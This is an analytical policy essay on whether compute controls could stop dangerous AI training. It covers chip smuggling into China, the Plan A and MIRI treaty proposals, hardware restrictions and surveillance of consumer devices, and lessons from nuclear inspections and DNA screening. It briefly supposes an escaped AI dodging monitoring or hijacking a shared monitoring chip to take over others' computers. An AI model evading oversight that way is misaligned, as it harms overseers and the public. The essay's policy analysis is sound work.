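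Smugglers have evaded one existing control on AI chips, the United States' restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the AI compute in China. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. The median is 3.3 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, and the range is about 1.5 to 8 per cent.

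Whether that is a lot depends on which danger the controls are meant to prevent. Epoch AI has also argued that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to close most of the gap with the largest American ones. The controls have worked better at keeping China from overtaking the United States than one would expect from the number of smuggled chips. But smugglers have delivered enough chips for 66 training runs of 10,000 chips each, which is a lot if one run of that size is dangerous.

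A future agreement might lose track of fewer chips than the American controls did. Those controls had no reliable way of following a chip after its sale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was still urging the government to set up ways to learn how much smuggling there was, where it happened and who was doing it (CNAS, 2025). It also suggested requiring foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips were not in China. China had no reason to help enforce a rule aimed at itself, but a joint agreement would require it to declare all its chips, including the smuggled ones. However, the smuggled chips have the worst paperwork, so they would be the easiest for a government that meant to cheat to leave out.

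### The missing 1.5 per cent in *Plan A*

The AI Futures Project expects a joint agreement to do much better. Its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China take control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that both countries can audit. Most chips are in enormous data centres, and the two governments trace the rest through manufacturers' customer records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), also by Alexander, reports that the project expects the governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

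Coverage of 98.5 per cent is ambitious, because the remaining 1.5 per cent is less than half of the median estimate for smuggling into China alone. That remainder could still be a lot of hardware. If the percentage applies to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 300,000 would be hidden, and together they could reach 10^27 FLOP in a little over three months. Alexander also applies the percentage to China's own chips. China had about two million, so 30,000 would be hidden, and the same run would take more than two and a half years. Both totals would be larger by the time of any agreement.

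The authors think this is tolerable because even their worst case would unfold slowly. Alexander describes that case as a country that hides 1.5 per cent of its compute and uses it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that this AI would need somewhat more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and to give the country a decisive advantage. That should be enough time for the agreement to achieve its purpose. In the scenario, the two countries let monitored AI advance as fast as they consider safe, pause at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work out, by about 2040, how to make superintelligence safe.

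This reasoning is sound for a race between two states, if the estimate of ten years is right. It does not apply to a terrorist group or a careless company, which could cause a catastrophe without overtaking anyone. If a model that helped people make pandemic viruses took 10,000 chips to train, a hidden stock of 300,000 would be 30 times what was needed, however far ahead the monitored systems were. The 98.5 per cent figure is therefore not suitable as a general standard for coverage.

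Alexander accepts a related limit. He writes that once university-sized hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, countries that distrust each other can no longer make a reliable deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. The plan keeps taxes and redesigned chips in reserve for consumer devices. It aims to finish before university-sized hardware is enough, so it can tolerate missing chips only until then.

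### Countries outside an agreement

All of this assumes that the countries with the chips have signed. MIRI, the institute where Scher and Barnett work, argues that an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence could succeed even if some countries refused to join. Members would include the United States, China and the main countries in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. They would stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to other countries, and would monitor what outsiders did on chips rented from members. Chips that outsiders already owned would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

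Members would also offer other countries incentives to join, such as supervised access to members' computers and help with the costs for poorer states. A country that stayed out and tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralise its large clusters, so it could not simply sign, stockpile chips and withdraw.

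The plan depends heavily on China. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. A coalition without China would therefore face a rival with its own chip supply, and export controls would slow that rival but not stop it. The plan depends less on small countries, which have few chips and cannot make more.

Even in countries outside the agreement, chips may wear out too slowly to prevent a dangerous training run. Suppose such a country has 1,000 H100s and loses a fifth of them every year, while a dangerous run takes 10,000. If the number needed falls to a third of its previous level each year, the country will have enough after about two years and eight months, when some 560 of its chips still work. Its stock shrinks faster than the requirement only if better methods cut the requirement by a factor of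 less than 1.25 a year. MIRI acknowledges that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, though it expects this to take a country with little compute many years. That is plausible if the country has to make all the discoveries itself, but much less plausible if it can read about them.

MIRI lists several other ways outsiders could weaken an agreement. A few leading researchers might move to a country without restrictions, and a member might secretly send its own research there. Companies outside the agreement could undercut competitors that have to pay for compliance, and those competitors would then lobby against joining. Small countries might stay out because monitoring everyone else is expensive. Worst of all, if one country raced for superintelligence and the others doubted they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and race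 as well.

MIRI also holds that a single reckless project anywhere could undo everyone else's caution. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that partial adoption is good enough, unless the coalition can find and stop nearly every such project. It could probably stop a project that needs tens of thousands of chips, because satellites can see the site and the host country has trade and hardware to lose. But the coalition could not see a cluster of 100 chips, and the host government may not know about it either, so threatening that government would achieve little.

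## Extending controls to ordinary computers

If the danger threshold fell to the size of a gaming PC, satellite images and electricity bills would no longer help identify dangerous machines, which would look like any other. Governments would have to act on the devices themselves or on the people who use them. In rough order of intrusiveness, they could limit how many powerful devices factories make, have manufacturers redesign chips so that they cannot train AI, require chips to run only approved code, monitor what devices run, or watch people. Machines already sold without such controls would be a problem for every option except the last. In the earlier example with a billion capable machines, only 10,000 could go unmonitored if the risk was to stay at 1 per cent a century.

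### Limiting production

The AI Futures Project considered consumer hardware because somebody might link many small devices to train one large model. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that the project estimated training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. Small chips have little memory and lose much of their speed waiting for data from one another. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that used specialised AI chips in different places. Alexander can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting enough devices, but not secretly.

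If AI set off an economic boom, consumer hardware might grow so much that someone could gather the equivalent of 5 to 10 per cent of today's devices without attracting attention. If production looked likely to roughly double, the project would consider a cap-and-trade scheme, redesigned chips, or both. Under cap-and-trade, a government fixes a total and lets companies buy and sell permits within it. Hardware buyers would in effect pay a tax but would not need a licence, and manufacturers could sell unlimited numbers of redesigned chips. Without a boom, consumer computing would not double until the mid-2030s.

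All of this concerns the compute that frontier training takes today, so it offers little reassurance if the danger threshold is far lower. Suppose that training would take 5 per cent of the world's eight billion phones and computers, or 400 million devices. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, one average device will be enough after about 18 years, and if it falls tenfold a year, after less than nine. A gaming PC would be enough sooner, because it is much faster than the average phone and isn't slowed by communicating with other devices over a network.

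A production cap helps against pooling because pooling depends on the total amount of hardware. Once a single device is enough, a cap at twice today's production would still leave billions of devices. A government that relied on a cap alone would have to end almost all sales of capable computers to the public.

Even the mild version makes computers more expensive and gives officials something valuable to hand out. Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, complains that Plan A would create "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning profits that exist only because the state keeps something scarce. The AI Futures Project quotes him at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*.

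### Chips that cannot train AI

A chip that "cannot" train AI can still do so, but only very slowly. Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, as do many calculations in graphics and science. AI chips do this faster because they have large circuits designed for it and a lot of memory close by to supply them with data. A designer could leave these features out of a consumer chip, or slow down its connections to other chips. Regulators could then test samples of each chip model before it went on sale, as they do with cars.

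Today's dividing line is less clear than Alexander suggests. He reassures readers that an H100 costs $40,000, so any cheaper device they own does not contain one. But the consumer graphics card in the earlier examples does about a quarter as many operations per second as an H100, although it has much less memory. Wherever the law drew the line, manufacturers would have good reason to design chips just below it, and regulators would then have good reason to lower it.

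Better training methods would also gradually offset the slowdown from redesigned cards. Suppose a redesigned card trains models 1,000 times more slowly than an ordinary one. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the redesign delays dangerous training by a little over six years. If it falls by a factor of ten, the delay is three years. Such a delay may still be worthwhile.

The option is even weaker against someone who already has the weights of a dangerous model and only needs to run it. A chip too slow to run that model usefully would also be bad at the AI features that people buy new computers for, because both use much the same arithmetic.

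Slower chips are in one respect the safest option on the list. They transmit no data about their owners and have no remote switch, so a government cannot use them to spy on people. The political danger is indirect, because people with weak computers have to rent computing power from large companies, which can see what their customers do and cut them off.

### Chips that run only approved code

Under code signing, an approving body checks a program and attaches a digital signature made with a secret key. The chip uses a stored matching public key to check the signature before the program starts, and will not run anything unsigned or altered. iPhones and games consoles already work roughly like this. A 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong would require code signing for AI chips that cost more than $1,000.

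A price limit would leave out a lot of hardware. The ten older data-centre chips in Puri's calculation cost a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, so each would be exempt. And if computing power per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.3 a year, in about nine years $1,000 will buy ten times as much as it does now.

A lower price limit would still leave a gap. A signature shows who approved a program, but the program's behaviour depends on the data it receives, and a model's weights are data. A signed program for running AI models would run a dangerous one too, unless the approving body also kept a list of permitted models. Programming tools are a bigger problem because anyone with an approved copy of Python can use it to run code that nobody has reviewed. The approving body would have to ban such tools or confine them to the slow parts of the machine, which would mostly burden programmers,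 scientists and hobbyists.

Whoever holds the signing key decides what software people can use. A government could refuse to sign an encrypted messaging app, or withdraw approval from one that protesters relied on. A thief who copied the key could approve any software for every chip that accepts it. Requiring signatures from several independent bodies would make both abuse and theft harder, but any one of them could then block an urgent security update.

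### Monitoring what devices run

A government could require each device to report on itself instead of restricting software. A tamper-resistant part of the chip might count operations, record which programs ran, or compare stored models with a list of dangerous ones. Owners would have more freedom to run what they liked than under software restrictions, but much less privacy.

Inspectors can visit a data centre and check that nobody has interfered with the equipment, but the owner of a home computer has unlimited time alone with it. He can keep it offline, feed the monitor false data or try to remove the monitor. Monitoring would therefore work best on careless owners, who have little reason to evade it, and worst on determined attackers.

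It would also produce many false alarms. Suppose again that there are a billion machines and 100 attempts at a catastrophe each year. If the monitor catches all 100 but wrongly flags one innocent machine in 1,000 each year, the police get a million false alarms, or 10,000 for every attacker. Reading more of what is on each machine would lower that number but reduce privacy further. No known method detects only the dangerous computations and leaves everything else private.

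Somebody also has to act on a correct alarm. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of a mass shooter who killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier for posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. The company decided the posts did not show a credible, imminent plan, and did not contact the police.

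Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring home computers is either possible or right. The false alarms support both doubts, because a million searches of innocent people's homes each year would be unworkable and unjust.

### Watching people

Bostrom (2019) describes what very intensive surveillance might look like and calls it the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can see them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers.

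This surveillance would reach old and offline computers, which the hardware controls miss. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break anyone's encryption, because they could see everything people typed or had on their screens.

He calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might even save money, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. But the $140 is an illustrative assumption, not a forecast. People would also have to review what the software flagged. If each person's feed went to an officer for five minutes once a month, the stations would need about four million full-time officers.

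The tags might record a lot of computer use that the monitoring software could not interpret. Someone typing at a desk looks the same whether they are training a spam filter or a dangerous model, so the software would have to work out what the code did. A careless owner would not behave suspiciously, and an AI that had escaped its user's control would not be wearing a tag.

One country that stayed out could also defeat the scheme. Bostrom considers a biological weapon that a single person could use to kill billions. He compares a state that refused such surveillance, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He thinks other states would have grounds for complaint, though in practice they would be pressing a democracy to watch its citizens at home.

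He also thinks a public frightened by the destruction of a few great cities might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The monitor in the example above would flag 10,000 innocent people for every real plotter.

Bostrom's best argument for starting early is that a surveillance system would take many years to build, while a new danger might come with only days or hours of warning. This is quite realistic for AI, since a leak of model weights could lower the danger threshold overnight. A state could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom admits that this would make oppression more likely, and quotes a warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle.

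### Could slower progress make this unnecessary?

People who agree that AI is very dangerous still disagree about whether stopping it would eventually require this kind of control. In 2026 Adam Scholl started a long argument on LessWrong by writing that training a superintelligence on a laptop is probably possible in principle. He supports bans on AI data centres or powerful chips, which he thinks could be about as light as the International Atomic Energy Agency's controls and could seriously slow AI. But he expects somebody to build superintelligence eventually unless governments adopt much more burdensome or invasive measures. He thinks it is conceivable that people could learn to screen the computations on every laptop without violating rights more than nuclear inspections do, but not obvious that this is possible or that anyone will manage it in time.

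The main reply was that "eventually" could mean more than 100 years, and that in the meantime governments could stop the development of faster chips and more efficient algorithms, require signed code on expensive AI chips, and spend decades designing hardware that blocks dangerous programs without spying on its owner. This reply appears to have come from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, judging by how Tarleton, another participant, refers to the speakers. Habryka was about 85 per cent confident that ending large industrial investment in AI research would be enough, without any need to pursue independent researchers. He accepted that drastic and invasive measures would be unavoidable once an ordinary laptop could train a superintelligence, but argued that governments can prevent things from getting that far.

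His figure of a century requires very slow progress. In the earlier example, a consumer card was about 32,000 times too slow to repeat a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. Closing that gap takes 100 years only if chips and algorithms together improve by no more than 11 per cent a year. If superintelligence needed 10,000 times as much compute, the limit would be 22 per cent. Chip performance for the same money has alone been improving by about 30 per cent a year, so governments would have to slow progress in both chips and algorithms. Another participant in the thread thought it more likely that a cluster too small to count as a data centre could train models better than today's in 10 to 15 years.

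Tarleton doubted that ending industrial research would be enough, because he thought someone might well discover a much more efficient kind of AI through theory alone. He distinguished methods that work on one PC but can be found only through expensive experiments from those that can be found without them. Limits on large clusters would delay only the first kind. To delay the second, governments would have to restrict what individuals research and publish. Barnett's finding that about half of published innovations took no more than eight H100s, or no more compute than GPT-2, supports Tarleton's view. Habryka can point out that the amount needed has been growing, and that small improvements to existing models are not a new kind of AI.

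Tarleton also questioned whether requiring signed code would be as light a restriction as nuclear controls, because it would limit what far more people could do. He agreed that little would change in practice if unrestricted general-purpose processors stayed on sale and only a few chipmakers had to comply. That is true as long as those processors are too weak to be dangerous. If they become powerful enough to be dangerous, people could use them to get around the rule, and preventing that would mean extending it to nearly every computer.

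The nuclear precedent is also of limited help. A participant who appears to be Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in physics, replied that physicists may freely study and publish on lasers that might make uranium enrichment cheap, and that the authorities would step in only when somebody tried to build the finished system. His doctoral supervisor wrote a textbook chapter on the subject. Habryka thought the AI equivalent, stopping papers that report more efficient training, would deter most large investment.

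A similar argument followed the release of Plan A. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted sharing advanced AI research to be a crime. The project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and that restricting speech is generally bad, though it was open to going further if there were political will. Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms, while banning new open-weight models. Publishing algorithms spreads power among more companies, but it also gives the latest methods to everyone with a small computer. The plan includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, and its defenders expect most of that progress to depend on large-scale compute. If they are wrong, publishing algorithms will lower the danger threshold faster.

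### Are chip rules ordinary regulation?

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander responds to people who called Plan A a global panopticon. He writes that regulation can do harm directly, by making something expensive or unavailable, or indirectly, through the powers the state acquires to enforce it. America's ban on cocaine brought no-knock police raids, street searches and drug cartels, while its rules for Xanax, his model for the chip rules, mostly brought paperwork, some shortages and a lot of annoyance for doctors.

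He also argues that his critics overlook what governments already do. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, certify their physical security and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing, and hardly anyone called the rules dystopian. Banks know who their customers buy from, even when the purchase is a $9.99 sandwich, and AI companies already read some conversations and discuss whether to report them. Plan A would at least stop companies from keeping some consumers' data.

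Several readers answered that they also objected to the existing surveillance and that it was no reason to add more. Others said that AI chips are too similar to ordinary ones for the distinction to last. A reader who ran old server hardware at home was less worried about losing a laptop than about having to register a powerful workstation, or about chips that restrict what their owners can do. Most people would never notice such a rule, but it would affect those who write free software and run their own models. Their work gives everyone else an alternative when a large company treats its customers badly.

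Alexander is right about the rules he defends, since inspecting TSMC does not require searching homes and a temporary tax on laptops is not tyranny. But his own comparison fails if ordinary computers become dangerous. A government would then be looking for something small and cheap that millions of people already had at home and did not want to give up, and enforcement would look much more like the ban on cocaine than the rules for Xanax. He seems to accept this. Introducing the plan in Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that completely stopping technological progress might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown, and that he would rather avoid both. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, likewise told Semafor that its members are "not exactly de-growthers".

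### Repression and single points of failure

Critics see a danger of repression even in controls that stop at data centres. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier's objection that the worst horrors of the past came more often from the state than from commerce. Plan A would let officials tap data-centre networks and shut down most training compute. Krier argues that its checks are designed to catch countries that break the agreement, not governments that abuse it.

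The AI Futures Project replies that the American government can already see into data centres, and that a president can take control of an AI company through emergency powers or block its sales. The taps would let the public and foreign governments see what Washington sees, which should make abuse harder to hide. This is a fair answer for training runs in data centres, but it would not work for home computers. The public gains something from seeing how a company trains a powerful AI, whereas publishing the contents of private laptops would only add to the invasion of privacy.

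*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, examines how well it would protect people who only use AI. The taps would make the text of people's conversations with AI physically accessible to governments. The plan includes a promise that companies will not retain some of that data, but this covers only a small share of use. At the plan's highest caps, fully private use gets a millionth as much hardware as use with no such promise. The critique adds that a government could drop the promise and keep the taps. In the discussion that followed, the AI Futures Project replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that governments could also turn any of the alternatives to authoritarian ends. A commenter drew a gloomier conclusion from that last point, arguing that for almost any plan that spreads power, there is a nearly identical one that concentrates it,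 which those in charge have reason to prefer.

This is even more true of ordinary computers, because the protections are the easiest part to remove. A system that searches a billion machines for dangerous models could also search for leaked documents or banned books if someone changed its list of targets. A signing body could change its policy in an afternoon. Redesigned chips are harder to misuse this way, because a government that wanted to spy through them would first have to replace them.

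Universal monitoring would also create a shared vulnerability. If every computer contained the same monitoring chip, through which the authorities could inspect or stop it, one flaw or stolen key could expose them all. A hostile state could use it to shut down another country's hospitals and banks. An escaped AI could use it to take over other people's computers, so the safeguard might help cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Using several designs from different suppliers would limit the damage from any one flaw, but would leave more flaws to find and fix.

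Bostrom warns that if a world government enforced the surveillance system and a harmful ideology or interest group captured that government, there might be no other country left to serve as an example of a different way to live, and the mistake could become permanent. He also describes a milder harm: people who believe that everything they say is recorded may become bland and cautious, and so less likely to criticise those who watch them.

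Permanent repression could be about as bad as the catastrophe, so an assessor can compare their risks directly. Suppose the two are equally bad, and monitoring cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Even ignoring its other drawbacks, the monitoring is worth having only if it adds less than 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk of a lasting global dictatorship. If attackers are a thousand times rarer, the limit falls to 0.0009 points, or about one in 110,000 a year, which no government could credibly promise to meet.

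The uncertainty about how many people would attempt a catastrophe therefore matters even more here than it did for the money. It is also a reason to prefer measures that officials cannot easily turn to other uses, such as redesigned chips, over those that let them see into every home. A state that builds the more intrusive measures in advance takes on the risk of abuse immediately but benefits only if ordinary computers become dangerous.

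## What other safeguards with gaps have achieved

Nobody has tried to monitor a billion computers for dangerous AI, but other safeguards have run for decades with known gaps. Four useful comparisons are inspections of nuclear material, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, filtering of internet traffic with forged addresses, and the software that stops copiers and image editors from reproducing banknotes.

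| Safeguard | Smallest leak that does serious harm | Coverage | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspections | Material for one bomb, officially 8 kg of plutonium | Declared material in about 190 states | Making the material takes large plants and years of work |
| DNA screening | One dangerous order, if the customer can use it | About 80% of the industry, by old estimates | The laboratory work is hard |
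| Address filtering | One network that lets forged addresses out | At most three-quarters of networks tested in 2018–19 | Victims recover |
| Banknote detection | Large numbers of forged notes | Many copiers and leading image editors | Shops and banks check notes |

### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency counts losses in "significant quantities". Its glossary defines one as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for material lost in processing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives this amount as 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Some critics think a bomb would need only an eighth to a half as much.

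The limit is an absolute amount, so the necessary coverage depends on the size of the stock. A plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year has to account for 99.9 per cent of it to notice that 8 kg is missing. A laboratory with 5 kg could lose all of it, and the loss would still be too small for one bomb by the official measure.

The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. For the most sensitive material, it aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting such a loss.

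Inspectors can meet these goals without measuring everything precisely. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans of plutonium and a thief takes a little from 100 of them. Inspectors who carefully measure 22 cans at random have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one he stole from. A thief who empties a single can would probably escape that sample, but quickly weighing every can would catch him. Finding one dangerous computer among 1,000 is much harder. Unless some quick test works on all of them, inspectors have to examine 900 for a 90 per cent chance of finding it.

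Baker found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under International Atomic Energy Agency inspection. States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all did this while the agency was inspecting their declared sites, and its inspectors did not discover it. Iraq's secret programme used buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and the agency learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after the country lost the 1991 Gulf War.

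The governments that negotiated the inspections had designed them to check declared facilities. According to Baker, they apparently did so because they expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought most countries could not make bomb material on their own, and doubted that anyone would accept more intrusive searches.

After Iraq, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and swab them for traces of uranium. Inspectors still rely on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. The protocol helped them discover that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material. Baker knows of no state that tried to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant with the protocol in force, but that may be because few of the states that accepted it wanted a bomb.

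Ruling out a secret programme is also slow. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency has concluded that 75 states have no such programme and is still evaluating 63 others that have the protocol. About 46 per cent of these evaluations are unfinished, almost the same share as in 2021.

All of this requires states to let inspectors in. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent (about ten significant quantities) when Israel, and later the United States, attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. The agency withdrew its inspectors that month, and a year later it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. It also did not know the precise location of one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants. In November 2026, Reuters' *IAEA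 increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran had still not admitted inspectors to that plant or to any of the sites bombed in 2025. By then the agency had not checked the enriched uranium for 17 months, though it aims to detect the loss of such material within one month.

Even so, no state has acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal before acquiring them. Inspections are part of the reason, but so is the difficulty of making the material, which gave spies, diplomats and air forces time to act. Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor several years before the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the building had very probably been a reactor.

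A large AI training run, like a bomb programme, requires someone to accumulate a large enough stock. If a dangerous run takes 10,000 chips, a few hundred missing ones matter about as much as a missing kilogram of plutonium, though smugglers have already moved far more chips than that. The comparison fails if a single computer is dangerous, because its owner has nothing to accumulate, the machine gives off no radiation, and a thief can copy a model's weights without leaving anything missing from an inventory.

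### Synthetic DNA

A biologist can order a stretch of DNA by sending its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) noted that screening was voluntary and that some American suppliers and many foreign ones skipped it to save money.

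No good current figure exists for the share of the gene synthesis market that screens. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009) reported that five companies, which said they had about 80 per cent of the world's capacity, had founded an industry screening group. Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* later put the group, by then larger, at roughly 80 per cent of the industry.

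Measuring coverage by share of capacity gives little weight to small suppliers, but an attacker may need only one of them. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, has identified more than 700 companies in 81 countries that provide synthetic DNA or RNA, including resellers and makers of benchtop machines that print DNA in the customer's laboratory. If five companies have 80 per cent of the capacity, hundreds of others share the remaining 20 per cent.

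Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* sets its targets as percentages of companies. More than 80 per cent should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives 2030 as the date for both targets.

Suppose 700 companies exactly meet these targets, and that the 90 per cent applies to those that screen. Then 140 do not screen, and another 56 screen badly. An attacker who knows which 196 companies are lax can simply order from one of them. One who has to guess has a 28 per cent chance of picking a lax company with the first order. If refused orders have no consequences, the chance of finding one rises to 63 per cent after three orders and 96 per cent after ten. If every refusal leads to an arrest, the chance stays at 28 per cent.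 This is why the Institute for Progress also wants to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are lax, and why it matters that suppliers report the orders they refuse.

Tests have shown that some suppliers and screening tools fail to stop sequences that they should.

The United States has recently tightened its rules. Since 2024 it had required scientists with federal funding to buy from suppliers that said they screened. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace those rules. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes what it requires:

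- Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has verified.
- Suppliers must verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- Screening services must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
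- Buyers who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it covers only people and organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research. A supplier that sells to both funded and private customers may screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier in the American market, and similar bills are before both chambers.

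According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. Honest buyers need this list, but it also narrows an attacker's search, because companies missing from it are more likely to be lax.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a *Science* article, reports other doubts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but does not require it.

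Other countries may follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, notes that the European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that even without a treaty, foreign suppliers might start screening to keep their American customers. But a supplier with only local customers would not have that incentive.

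Screening DNA orders is much closer to the problem of a single dangerous computer than nuclear inspection is, because one lapse can be enough to cause harm and a laboratory can copy the DNA it receives. The main protection against gaps in screening has been the difficulty of the laboratory work that follows delivery. Righetti expects most science graduates to fail at that work even with a good AI coach.

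Someone who orders DNA has to deal with a supplier, who sees the order and can report it. A cloud company that rents out computing power has a similar opportunity. But someone who runs a downloaded model at home deals with nobody, like the owner of an old benchtop machine. The new rule for benchtop machines resembles the proposal for chips that run only approved code, and neither covers equipment that people already own.

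### Forged internet addresses

Every packet of data on the internet carries a source address, which the sender fills in. An attacker can fill in the victim's address and send short requests to thousands of servers. The servers send their much longer replies to the victim and overload its connection.

An internet provider knows which addresses it has given its customers, so it can simply discard any outgoing packet with a different source address. The body that sets the internet's technical standards has recommended this since 2000.

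In *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (2019), Matthew Luckie and colleagues measured how many networks had complied, using a program on volunteers' computers that tried to send packets with forged addresses. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks tested let such packets out. The volunteers were not a random sample of internet users, so the true share could be higher or lower. Luckie's team alerted the operators of networks that failed and got about 350 blocks of addresses fixed, but roughly ten times as many remained open.

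Operators have little reason to hurry, because filtering protects other people's networks and not their own. In Hirshleifer's story, an islander who neglects his dyke is flooded himself, whereas a network that does not filter exposes other networks to attack. The victim cannot protect itself by filtering its own outgoing traffic, and the packets that reach it come from real servers with genuine addresses.

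One network that doesn't filter out forged requests can be enough for a very large attack. In February 2018, attackers sent 1.35 terabits a second to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They used a type of server whose replies can be about 50,000 times as long as the request. At that ratio, an attacker has to send only 27 megabits a second of forged requests, which an ordinary office connection can carry. If 95 per cent of networks filtered these requests instead of 75 per cent, attackers would have to search longer for a network that didn't, but the largest possible attack would be the same size.

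Other defences did more. GitHub was working normally again in about ten minutes, after a company that specialises in absorbing such attacks took over its traffic. The developers of the server software then switched off the vulnerable feature by default. An earlier campaign to warn operators helped cut the number of time servers open to this kind of abuse by more than 92 per cent, Marc Kührer and colleagues reported in 2014. Attackers have also found a substitute for forged addresses. The record attacks of 2024 and 2025 came from huge numbers of hacked devices, which can overwhelm a victim without forging any.

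Of the four cases, this one most supports the argument for near-total coverage. A cheap measure that most networks have adopted does little to stop an attacker who looks for the networks that haven't, as the earlier calculation for attackers who search predicts. But the measure was voluntary, so it is weak evidence of what inspectors with legal powers could achieve. The world has tolerated the gaps because websites recover from these attacks, but three-quarters coverage would have been almost useless if a single attack could have ended civilisation.

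### Banknotes

Companies already build a safeguard against counterfeiting into many ordinary devices. A group of central banks developed software that recognises protected banknotes, and makers of imaging hardware and software have adopted it voluntarily. Adobe's Photoshop, a widely used image editor, has blocked users from opening clear scans of many banknotes since the early 2000s. Many colour copiers detect a pattern of small rings that central banks print on the notes, and do not produce a usable copy when it is present.

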